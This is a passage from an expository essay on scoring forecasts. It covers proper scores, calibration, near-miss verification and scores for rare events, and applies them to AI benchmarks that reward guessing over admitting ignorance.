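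The Brier score squares the gap. If the forecaster believes q and says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. With a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The Brier score is proper because an honest forecast has the lowest expected score, and strictly proper because every other forecast has a higher one. The logarithmic score that Williams and colleagues used for OpenAI's forecasts is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

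Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that converting a proper score to a skill score often makes it improper. If the baseline is the base rate from earlier years, its Brier score is a fixed number, and dividing by it keeps the score proper. If the baseline is the base rate of the season under test, the divisor depends on the outcomes. For an event that occurs on fewer than half of days, the divisor is smaller in seasons with fewer events, so errors in those seasons count for more. A forecaster can then gain slightly by stating probabilities lower than they believe. The gain disappears in large samples, but it is another reason to take the base rate from earlier years, as Clayton wanted.

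The choice of score matters just as much when the forecast is a quantity. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of 10 mm. The median is 0 and the mean is 4 mm. The expected absolute error is 4 for a forecast of 0 and 4.8 for a forecast of 4 mm. The expected squared error is 40 for a forecast of 0 and 24 for a forecast of 4 mm. In general, absolute error rewards forecasting the median and squared error rewards forecasting the mean. Absolute error favoured 100% in the earlier example because the median outcome is 1 when a 1 has a 70% chance.

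*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a score can mislead when it doesn't match the number forecasters report. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" knew how the price was generated and always forecast the correct mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the score in advance or telling them which number to report, such as the mean, and choosing a score that fits it.

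### Calibration and resolution

An honest forecaster may still know very little. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate honesty about one's knowledge from the knowledge itself:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error and resolution both depend on grouping the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, so it is high when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the weather.

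Take 100 days of forecasts:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 0.4 and the parts are

calibration error = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01

resolution = 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06

uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

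The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19. A constant forecast of 40% would score 0.24, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.24, or about 0.21.

This forecaster is overconfident, but saying 70% and 20% instead of 80% and 10% would help only a little, lowering the score to 0.18 and raising the skill to 0.25. To improve further, the forecaster would have to get better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The constant forecast of 40% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so calibration alone is a poor reason to trust a forecaster.

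### Should all ignorant forecasts score the same?

Meteorologists have often wanted a score to be equitable, meaning that all constant forecasts and all random forecasts get the same expected score. Percentage correct fails this test. In Finley's tornado data, always saying "no tornado" scores 98.2% and always saying "tornado" scores 1.8%. Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F), passes. Constant and random forecasts predict a tornado equally often, on average, on days with and without one, so H and F are equal on average and the expected score is zero.

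*Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains that under an inequitable score, a forecaster with some skill can rank below someone who guesses at random. The skilled forecaster might even get a better score by switching to random guesses.

For probability forecasts, however, equitability conflicts with rewarding honesty. Where it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting 30% has a Brier score of 0.21 and always forecasting 100% has one of 0.70. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no strictly proper score can avoid such differences. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for a forecast of p when the event occurs, and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. If the base rate is θ, someone who always forecasts p will average

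(1 − θ)S₀(p) + θS₁(p).

This is also the score that a forecaster expects after saying p while believing θ. A score can't be both strictly proper and equitable, because a strictly proper score requires this expected score to be lower at p = θ than at any other p, while an equitable score requires it to be the same for every p.

The proof covers scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast. It doesn't cover skill scores whose baseline comes from the same sample, though Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict exists there too. If they had to choose, they would give up equitability. That seems right, since some constant forecasts reflect more knowledge than others. In that climate, someone who always says 30% knows more than someone who always says 50%. The drawback is that unskilled forecasts no longer all get the same score, so Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a forecaster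 should have to beat the best unskilled forecast.

Equitability is still useful for yes-or-no forecasts, but the "equitable threat score", the modern name for Gilbert's ratio of success, doesn't have it. One of the cases that Hogan and colleagues work through has four days, two of them with the event. Suppose a forecaster picks two days at random:

| Hits | Probability | Equitable threat score | H − F |
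|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |

The average of H − F is zero, but the average equitable threat score is 1/6 − 1/18 = 0.11. Guessing gets a positive score on average because a very unlucky guess lowers the score less than a very lucky one raises it. Meteorologists named the score "equitable" in the early 1990s after noticing that it gives both constant forecasts the same score, but they overlooked random forecasts. The flaw is small in practice, because a random forecaster's expected score falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts, and Finley made 2,803. The same flaw is more serious in some scores for rare events.

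### Is every yes-or-no forecast a hedge?

A forecaster who believes that a tornado has a 10% chance, but may only say yes or no, has to say something they don't believe. Which answer pays depends on the score. Wilson and Ebert give formulas for the probability above which "yes" is the better answer. Applied to Finley's table, they give:

| Measure | Say "tornado" if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|
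| Percentage correct | 50% |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 19% |
| Peirce's H − F | 1.9% |
| Hit rate alone | 0% |

When the chance of a tornado is 10%, a forecaster should say "no tornado" to maximize Gilbert's score but "tornado" to maximize Peirce's. The probability threshold for forecasting a tornado under Gilbert's score depends on the final score, so nobody could know it exactly in advance.

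Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, doubts that anyone fully understands the properties that are supposed to prevent hedging. In the earlier talk, Jolliffe observed that forecasters' beliefs are almost always probabilities, so every yes-or-no forecast counts as a hedge under the usual definition. But the forecaster may only be following instructions. Such a forecast is also more definite than the forecaster's belief, whereas hedging in the everyday sense means being less definite.

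Jolliffe also noted that forecasters can't always exploit an inequitable score. Switching a random share of "yes" forecasts to "no" raises the percentage correct only if false alarms outnumber hits. This would have raised Finley's score, since he had 72 false alarms and 28 hits, but lowered that of the forecaster in the invented year of rain forecasts, who had 38 false alarms and 82 hits. It is therefore more useful to ask what rule a forecaster was told to follow, and whether the score fits that rule, than to call every departure from belief a hedge. In 1978 Murphy proposed asking forecasters for probabilities, so that they don't have to convert them to "yes" or "no".

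Even a proper score has little effect on forecasters who care more about something else. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Silver attributes this to viewers resenting unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. On those days the exaggeration adds (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225, to a Brier score that would otherwise be 0.0475. That is a large penalty, but a broadcaster that depends on its audience may accept it. We can't tell from the frequencies alone what the forecasters believed, because an honest but poorly calibrated forecaster could have produced the same record.

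### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Most AI benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on multiple-choice tests guessing is strictly better than abstaining, even for a model with no information about the answer, because a blind guess is sometimes right.

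Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of marking helps explain why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave very little.

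The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead came from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

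Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining costs nothing, a model with a probability p of being right expects

p − c(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t).

For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, a wrong answer loses 1, 3 and 9 points respectively. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the rule in each question, much as Gneiting recommends for human forecasters. They also want mainstream benchmarks to use the rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing.

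A single threshold can't distinguish a model that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scores are mixtures of threshold scores like this one, and a little algebra shows how the Brier score emerges. Suppose the evaluator uses thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 and gives t points for abstaining. The model answers whenever its confidence r is above t. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average score is

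ry + (1 − r²)/2 = [1 + y − (r − y)²]/2.

The squared term is the Brier score for the model's confidence, and the y rewards correct answers. A test needs both parts. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, reports accuracy as well as calibration error. On calibration error alone, a model could do perfectly by getting every question wrong and stating 0% confidence each time, as Kalai and colleagues observe. Its Brier score would be perfect too. Its average over thresholds would be 0.5, the same as for a program that always abstained, while a model that was always right and always certain would get 1.

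### Do models respond to the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on four leading models, using a simple safeguard against hallucination in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer competing on accuracy would have left the safeguard out. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

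The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that 11 leading models responded even less to penalties on tests of mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question.

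A model that abstains often may not be following the rule either. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when a higher threshold should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording of the prompt and not to the threshold. Even when the prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct, their decisions barely depended on the threshold.

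Moon's models are much smaller than the leading ones, which responded at least somewhat to the threshold in the test by Kalai and colleagues. An evaluator can still run the same check on any model by asking each question at several thresholds and counting how often the model declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never do that.

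Training seems to work better than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The last three columns here subtract the penalty times the percentage wrong from the percentage correct:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 10 |
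|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each version does best under the penalty it was trained with, and the version that makes the most mistakes would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard. A penalty of 1 seems a good trade-off, since it nearly halves the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by only one point. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but it responded only weakly. On a separate set of logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time.

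Stated thresholds have other limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely give a chatbot a threshold, so a model that follows the rule in a test might still guess in ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym is less dangerous than inventing a lift's weight limit. And if every reply must be marked correct, wrong or an abstention, no mark suits a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912" or a long biography with one false date.

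Some evaluators already penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a collection of documents before answering, and deducts 4 points per error, which raises that threshold to 80%. The products aren't told about the penalty, which makes the test closer to what a customer would experience. But a product designed to answer whenever it is at least 60% confident would do badly on this test even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

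### Forecasting contests

When AI systems predict events, evaluators can ask for probabilities and apply a proper score directly. *Foresight Arena* does this, and so does the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares AI systems with people on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

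Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic score. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of p and the bots gave it q, the professionals' lead on that question is

100 × ln(p/q).

A lead of 20 points means that p was about 22% larger than q, for example 61% where the bots forecast 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means that p was about 0.3% larger. Both teams answer the same questions, so neither can gain by getting easier ones. But the lead only compares the two teams, so they could tie without either of them beating the base rate.

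A proper score also stops rewarding honesty if contestants care only about coming first. Suppose a contest has one question, and every contestant believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is "yes". If everyone says 70%, they all tie. A contestant who says 71% instead wins outright if the answer is "yes", which they believe is 70% likely. Exaggerating slightly worsens their expected score but greatly improves their chance of winning. With many questions the temptation is weaker, but exaggerating still makes an unusually high total more likely. Organisers can remove the temptation by paying contestants in proportion to their scores, but a developer could still enter several bots that exaggerate to different degrees and advertise only the best one.

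## How should a near miss be scored?

The scores described so far compare each forecast only with the observation for the same place and time. A forecaster who puts a storm one grid cell away from where it occurs is therefore wrong twice, with a miss in one cell and a false alarm in the next, which meteorologists call the double penalty. If a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0, the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, while forecasting no storm at all would give an error of only 1.

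*Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (Haiden and Lledó, 2023) explains that the double penalty can make a detailed computer model look less accurate than a coarse one. The detailed model produces sharper storms, so it scores worse when they are slightly out of place. Yet a forecaster drafting a warning would rather see a misplaced storm than none.

### Four families of methods

Meteorologists proposed so many ways to score near misses that they set up a project to compare them. *Intercomparison of spatial forecast verification methods* (Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2009) sorts them into four families. Neighbourhood methods compare the forecast and the observations over an area around each point. Scale-separation methods split the error into fine and coarse patterns. Object-based methods pick out individual storms and compare their features. Field-deformation methods measure how far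 one would have to shift and stretch the forecast map to match the observed one.

*The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, by Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues, describes how the project tested these methods on invented storms with known errors. One forecast storm had the right size and shape but was 200 km too far east, and another was about 800 km too far east. Both scored −0.013 on Gilbert's ratio of success. A third, which overlapped the real storm mainly because it covered eight times the correct area, scored 0.084. On Peirce's H − F, the third storm scored 0.685 and the other two each scored −0.027.

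The newer methods did better, but each family has blind spots:

| Error in the forecast storm | Neighbourhood | Scale separation | Object-based | Field deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | Indirectly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Too large | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong proportions | No | No | Possibly | Yes |

The table shows which errors a method can identify. A method may give a lower score because of an error without identifying it. Scale separation, for example, found errors concentrated at about 128 km for the nearer storm and at 512 km or more for the farther one, but it could not show that displacement was the cause.

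### The fractions skill score

The most widely used neighbourhood method is the fractions skill score. At each grid cell, the meteorologist takes a window centred on that cell and works out the fraction of it that has a storm, once for the forecast (Pf) and once for the observations (Po). The score is

1 − Σ(Pf − Po)² / (ΣPf² + ΣPo²),

where the sums cover all the cells. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

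Take a line of cells with a storm in cell 5 and a forecast of a storm in cell 6. With windows of one cell, the forecast and the observations disagree completely. With windows of three, Po is 1/3 at cells 4, 5 and 6, and Pf is 1/3 at cells 5, 6 and 7, so they differ only at cells 4 and 7. The scores are

windows of one: 1 − 2/2 = 0

windows of three: 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 2/3

windows of five: 1 − (2/25)/(10/25) = 0.8.

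For a storm forecast d cells out of place and a window w cells wide, the score is 1 − d/w as long as w is at least d. A forecast of no storm scores 0 for every window size, so the near miss now scores higher when w is greater than d.

Meteorologists use the score to find the scale at which a forecast becomes useful. The usual threshold is halfway between the base rate and 1, which is just over 0.5 for a rare event. The formula gives a score of 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. A forecast that puts a small storm 20 km out of place is therefore useful for planning across an area about 40 km wide, but not for a single village.

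Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, criticise this threshold because its derivation uses two different baseline forecasts, one in the numerator and another in the denominator. Forecasts that score below the threshold can still have considerable skill. They suggest using the score of a random forecast as the baseline, calculated separately for each window size.

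That baseline rises quickly as the windows grow. Suppose the forecast and the observations each have rain in a tenth of the map's cells, scattered at random. The expected score is about 0.10 for single cells, 0.50 for three-by-three windows and 0.74 for five-by-five windows. Real rain falls in patches, which lowers these figures, but a score of 0.7 in a wide window may still show very little skill.

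*Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) reports that forecasters can also improve the score by forecasting too much rain. Suppose the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In Antonio's formula, forecasting rain 30% too often raises the score from 0.75 to 0.77. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing, for example, the wettest 5% of cells in the forecast with the wettest 5% in the observations, so that both maps have the same number of cells counted as rainy. This doesn't work for events that either happen or don't, such as lightning strikes.

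### Place, size and strength

Developers can't tell from a fractions skill score of 0.6 whether their model's storms are in the wrong place or too weak, and each error needs a different fix. Object-based methods separate these errors. A program called MODE groups neighbouring cells with rain above some threshold into objects, pairs each forecast object with a similar observed one, and compares their positions, areas and intensities. For the invented storms, it measured the errors in position and size perfectly, but it wrongly classified a storm with the wrong proportions as one that had rotated.

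The results depend on the threshold and on the maximum distance at which the program pairs two objects. If the objects are farther apart than that, the forecaster again gets one miss and one false alarm.

Ahijevych and colleagues also compared the methods with human judgement. About two dozen scientists rated real rain forecasts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which model had produced them. One model's forecasts for 1 June and 4 June 2005 both had a negative ratio of success for rain of at least 6 mm in an hour, but the panel rated the first significantly higher. The first captured a long band of storms from North Dakota to Texas, while the second predicted a prominent band of rain over Missouri and Arkansas that never appeared.

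The fractions skill score agreed with the panel. The 1 June forecast was useful in windows as small as 60 km for rain above 1 mm and 370 km for rain above 32 mm. The 4 June forecast wasn't useful at any threshold or window size tested. One field-deformation method agreed with the panel at a threshold of 1 mm but disagreed at 1.52 mm, so a small change in settings can reverse a ranking.

### What happens when models train on the score

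Most of the first AI weather models were trained on decades of past weather to minimize mean squared error, so the double penalty affected their forecasts as well as their scores.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring cells. A forecast of a full storm in one of them has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. Forecasting no storm also gives 1. Forecasting half a storm in each cell always gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a model trained on squared error will learn to forecast two half-storms, although the real storm always hits just one cell. As in the rainfall example, squared error favours the mean.

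Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing is best. Let the observed weather vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast vary around the same average with a standard deviation of s, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The mean squared error is

s² + 1 − 2ρs,

which is smallest when s = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (s = 1) has an error of 0.8, and one with s = 0.6 has an error of 0.64. The model can cut its error by a fifth just by making its weather 40% less variable, without getting any better at predicting where storms will be. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so the model smooths them the most.

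Google DeepMind's GraphCast shows the effect. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth. Subich and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the score used in training. The squared error above is the same as

(s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ).

The second term shrinks as s does, which is why smoothing reduces the penalty. The new score replaces the s in that term with the larger of s² and 1, and applies this correction separately to features of each size. With ρ = 0.6, the penalty is still 0.8 for a forecast with realistic variability, but it is now 0.96 for the smoothed forecast. After further training with the new score, the finest detail GraphCast could represent realistically went from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength improved.

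Newer, more detailed models have the same problem. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model that were trained on different scores and tested on British weather throughout 2023. The version trained on squared error was generally slightly better in point-by-point comparisons with observations. A version trained on a score that accounts for the size and location of features was generally better on neighbourhood scores, most clearly for wind, and its rain forecasts were sharper and more realistic. Which version is better therefore depends partly on whether the test gives credit for near misses. All the versions underestimated the heaviest rain.

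Forecasts with a low average error can also be physically unrealistic. A conference abstract in EMS's *Verification for AI- and physics-based weather prediction* (2026) reports that Bris, a Norwegian AI model, had a relatively good squared error for storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023, but missed important features of the storm. Its maps were too smooth at larger scales and had unrealistic noise at finer ones.

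### Probability forecasts as a way out

Another remedy is to train a model to produce an ensemble. Each member can then contain a full storm, with differences in the storm's location between members representing the uncertainty about where it will occur. Ben-Bouallègue points out in *What is a realistic forecast?* (2026) that giving a single forecast realistic variability can worsen its squared error, whereas making a probability forecast more reliable improves a proper score.

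A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome) over every possible threshold. But a good CRPS at each point does not guarantee a realistic map. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports that training directly on this score at high resolution produced spatially incoherent maps. This is likely because a score calculated separately at each point doesn't measure whether neighbouring points fit together.

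If AI models train on squared error, their lead over physics-based models on squared error might be partly an artefact. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check. It converts each model's single forecasts to probability forecasts with the same statistical method, based on what was observed when the model gave higher or lower values, and then calculates the CRPS. The conversion depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model gains nothing by damping all its forecasts at a place towards the average.

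In a simulation, four imaginary models had the same information but reported different numbers, such as the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. Their squared-error scores ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four scored 3.52 on the new measure. On real forecasts, GraphCast still beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model on this measure, so its advantage did not come only from damping. However, the new measure also works point by point, so the result shows that GraphCast's forecasts contain more information about the weather at each place, but not that its maps look like real weather.

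### Near misses in AI evaluation

The double penalty can occur wherever an AI system has to locate something. Suppose a program reviews code for bugs, and the only bug is on line 42. If it reports line 41, a strict grader counts a false alarm and a miss. A program that reports nothing gets only the miss. The evaluator could accept any report within three lines of the bug, which would work like a wider window. But a program that flagged every sixth line would then find every bug. As with the fractions skill score, the evaluator would need to know how well random reports do with the same tolerance.

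Most benchmarks are stricter and mark the whole answer right or wrong. This can make gradual progress look sudden. If a model has to produce ten digits and its errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is the chance of getting one right, raised to the tenth power:

| Each digit right | All ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
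| 99% | 90.4% |

A large improvement from 50% to 70% hardly changes the model's exact-match score, but a smaller one from 90% to 99% raises it by more than 55 points.

This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the sudden jumps often come from the metric. When they scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of edits needed to correct each one, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were sometimes exactly right.

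Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some sudden gains appear even under the Brier score. On some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until they became good enough at predicting text, and then improved quickly. All-or-nothing marking therefore explains some sudden gains but probably not all.

Even where the metric does explain the jump, the jump may matter to users. An accountant can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten, so for accounting the model does go from useless to useful quite suddenly. Partial credit is more helpful for predicting the jump. An all-or-nothing test gives a zero both to a model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack and to a model that can't start, although the first model's successor may well complete all ten.

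Partial credit can also encourage hedged answers, the equivalent of a blurred forecast map. If a medical benchmark gives half a point whenever the correct diagnosis appears somewhere in the answer, a model can score well by listing every plausible disease.

### Predicting the kind of failure

Evaluators can't predict which conversation a model will handle badly, so they predict how often each kind of failure will occur. OpenAI did this for 20 categories of misbehaviour in its deployment simulations. Each category works like a window in weather forecast verification, because a failure anywhere inside it counts towards the forecast.

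Wider categories make forecasts easier to get right, as wider windows do. Suppose an evaluator predicts 30 invented citations per 100,000 replies about law and 10 per 100,000 about medicine, and the real rates are the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, the forecast for both together is exactly right, at 20 per 100,000. That would satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model invents citations, but a hospital would face three times the rate predicted for medicine. Ahijevych and colleagues report that, in weather forecasting, a large enough window gives a perfect score to any forecast with the right total rainfall. An evaluator can get a similarly inflated score by choosing the categories after seeing the failures.

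### No agreed distance between tasks

Meteorologists also have to choose their tolerances. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, built a program for checking rain warnings that lets users select how much error to allow in timing and warning level. But everyone agrees on what an hour or a kilometre is, so a meteorologist can show the results for several tolerances and let readers pick the one that suits them.

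AI tasks have no such common measure. Counting the characters that differ between two answers is objective, but it can be badly misleading. If the correct dose of a drug is "15 mg", the wrong answer "150 mg" differs by only one character, while "fifteen milligrams" is correct but differs by many more.

Giving credit for each completed step has a similar weakness, because the evaluator has to decide what each step is worth. Suppose two models try to repair faulty software:

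| | Finds the cause | Repairs the fault | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Model B | 60% | 35% | 47.5 | 42.5 |

Model A scores higher with equal weights, and Model B scores higher when repairs count for more. Someone who will do the repairs themselves should probably choose A, and someone who wants the job finished should choose B. Publishing both percentages lets each of them decide.

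Evaluators can also check whether a partial-credit scheme agrees with experts' ratings of the same work, as meteorologists did with the rain forecasts. The evaluators would have to tell the experts what the work is for. Several members of the rain panel said afterwards that they had needed more guidance because a forecast's usefulness depends so much on who will use it and where.

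## How can predictions of rare events be judged?

Forecasters care a great deal about floods, record heat and other severe events, but the scores described so far are hard to interpret when events are very rare. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, show the problem with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They counted rain above a threshold as the event. As they raised the threshold, making the event rarer, the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F) both fell towards zero.

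### Why ordinary scores fade

Hits usually become rare faster than events do, because it is harder to predict 30 mm of rain at the right place and time than to predict 3 mm. Suppose a forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, and has a hit rate of p^0.2, where p is the base rate. Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls by 37%:

| Base rate | H | Correct forecasts | H − F | Gilbert's ratio of success | Extremal dependence index |
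|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 92.6% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 98.8% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 99.85% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 0.16 | 99.98% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

As events become rarer, the percentage correct approaches 100%, while the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F) and Gilbert's ratio approach zero. A weather service whose H − F fell from 0.59 to 0.16 couldn't tell whether its model was unusually bad at predicting severe storms or severe storms were harder to predict.

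The last column shows Ferro and Stephenson's remedy, the extremal dependence index:

(ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The index settles at two-thirds in this example and at about the same value for the Eskdalemuir forecasts. It need not shrink to zero itself, because it measures how quickly forecasts get worse as events get rarer. It is 0 for random forecasts, whose hit rate falls as fast as the base rate, and would approach 1 if the hit rate didn't fall at all.

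For Finley's tornado forecasts, H is 0.549 and F is 0.026, so the index is

(−3.643 + 0.600) / (−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72.

The caveat to this number is that Ferro and Stephenson want forecasters to adjust their forecasts first, so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. A meteorologist forecasting rainfall amounts can do this by changing the threshold for a warning. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts for 51 tornadoes, and they can't be adjusted now because he left only yes-or-no answers.

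The index depends only on H and F, so a season with more tornadoes doesn't change it unless the forecasts get better or worse. It always lies between −1 and 1. A forecaster with some skill can't raise it by randomly changing warnings to "no tornado". With an earlier version, forecasters could raise their score by randomly changing "no tornado" to warnings, and anyone who always forecast the event got a perfect score.

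The new index still partly has that flaw, because it equals 1 whenever there are no misses. Finley would have scored 1 if he had predicted all 51 tornadoes but also raised 2,000 false alarms. Ferro and Stephenson offer a symmetric version that avoids this problem, but it is undefined if any cell of the contingency table is zero. Finley's actual forecasts score 0.75 on it.

Neither version measures how many events a forecaster catches. If two forecasters' hit rates fall equally fast as events get rarer, their indices approach the same value, even if one always catches twice as many storms. The index is also uncertain when there are few events. Ferro and Stephenson's formula, which assumes adjusted forecasts, gives a 95% range of roughly ±0.12 for Finley's 51 tornadoes. With the same H and F but only five tornadoes, the range would be about ±0.39, however many quiet days he had forecast correctly.

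### Peirce's score again

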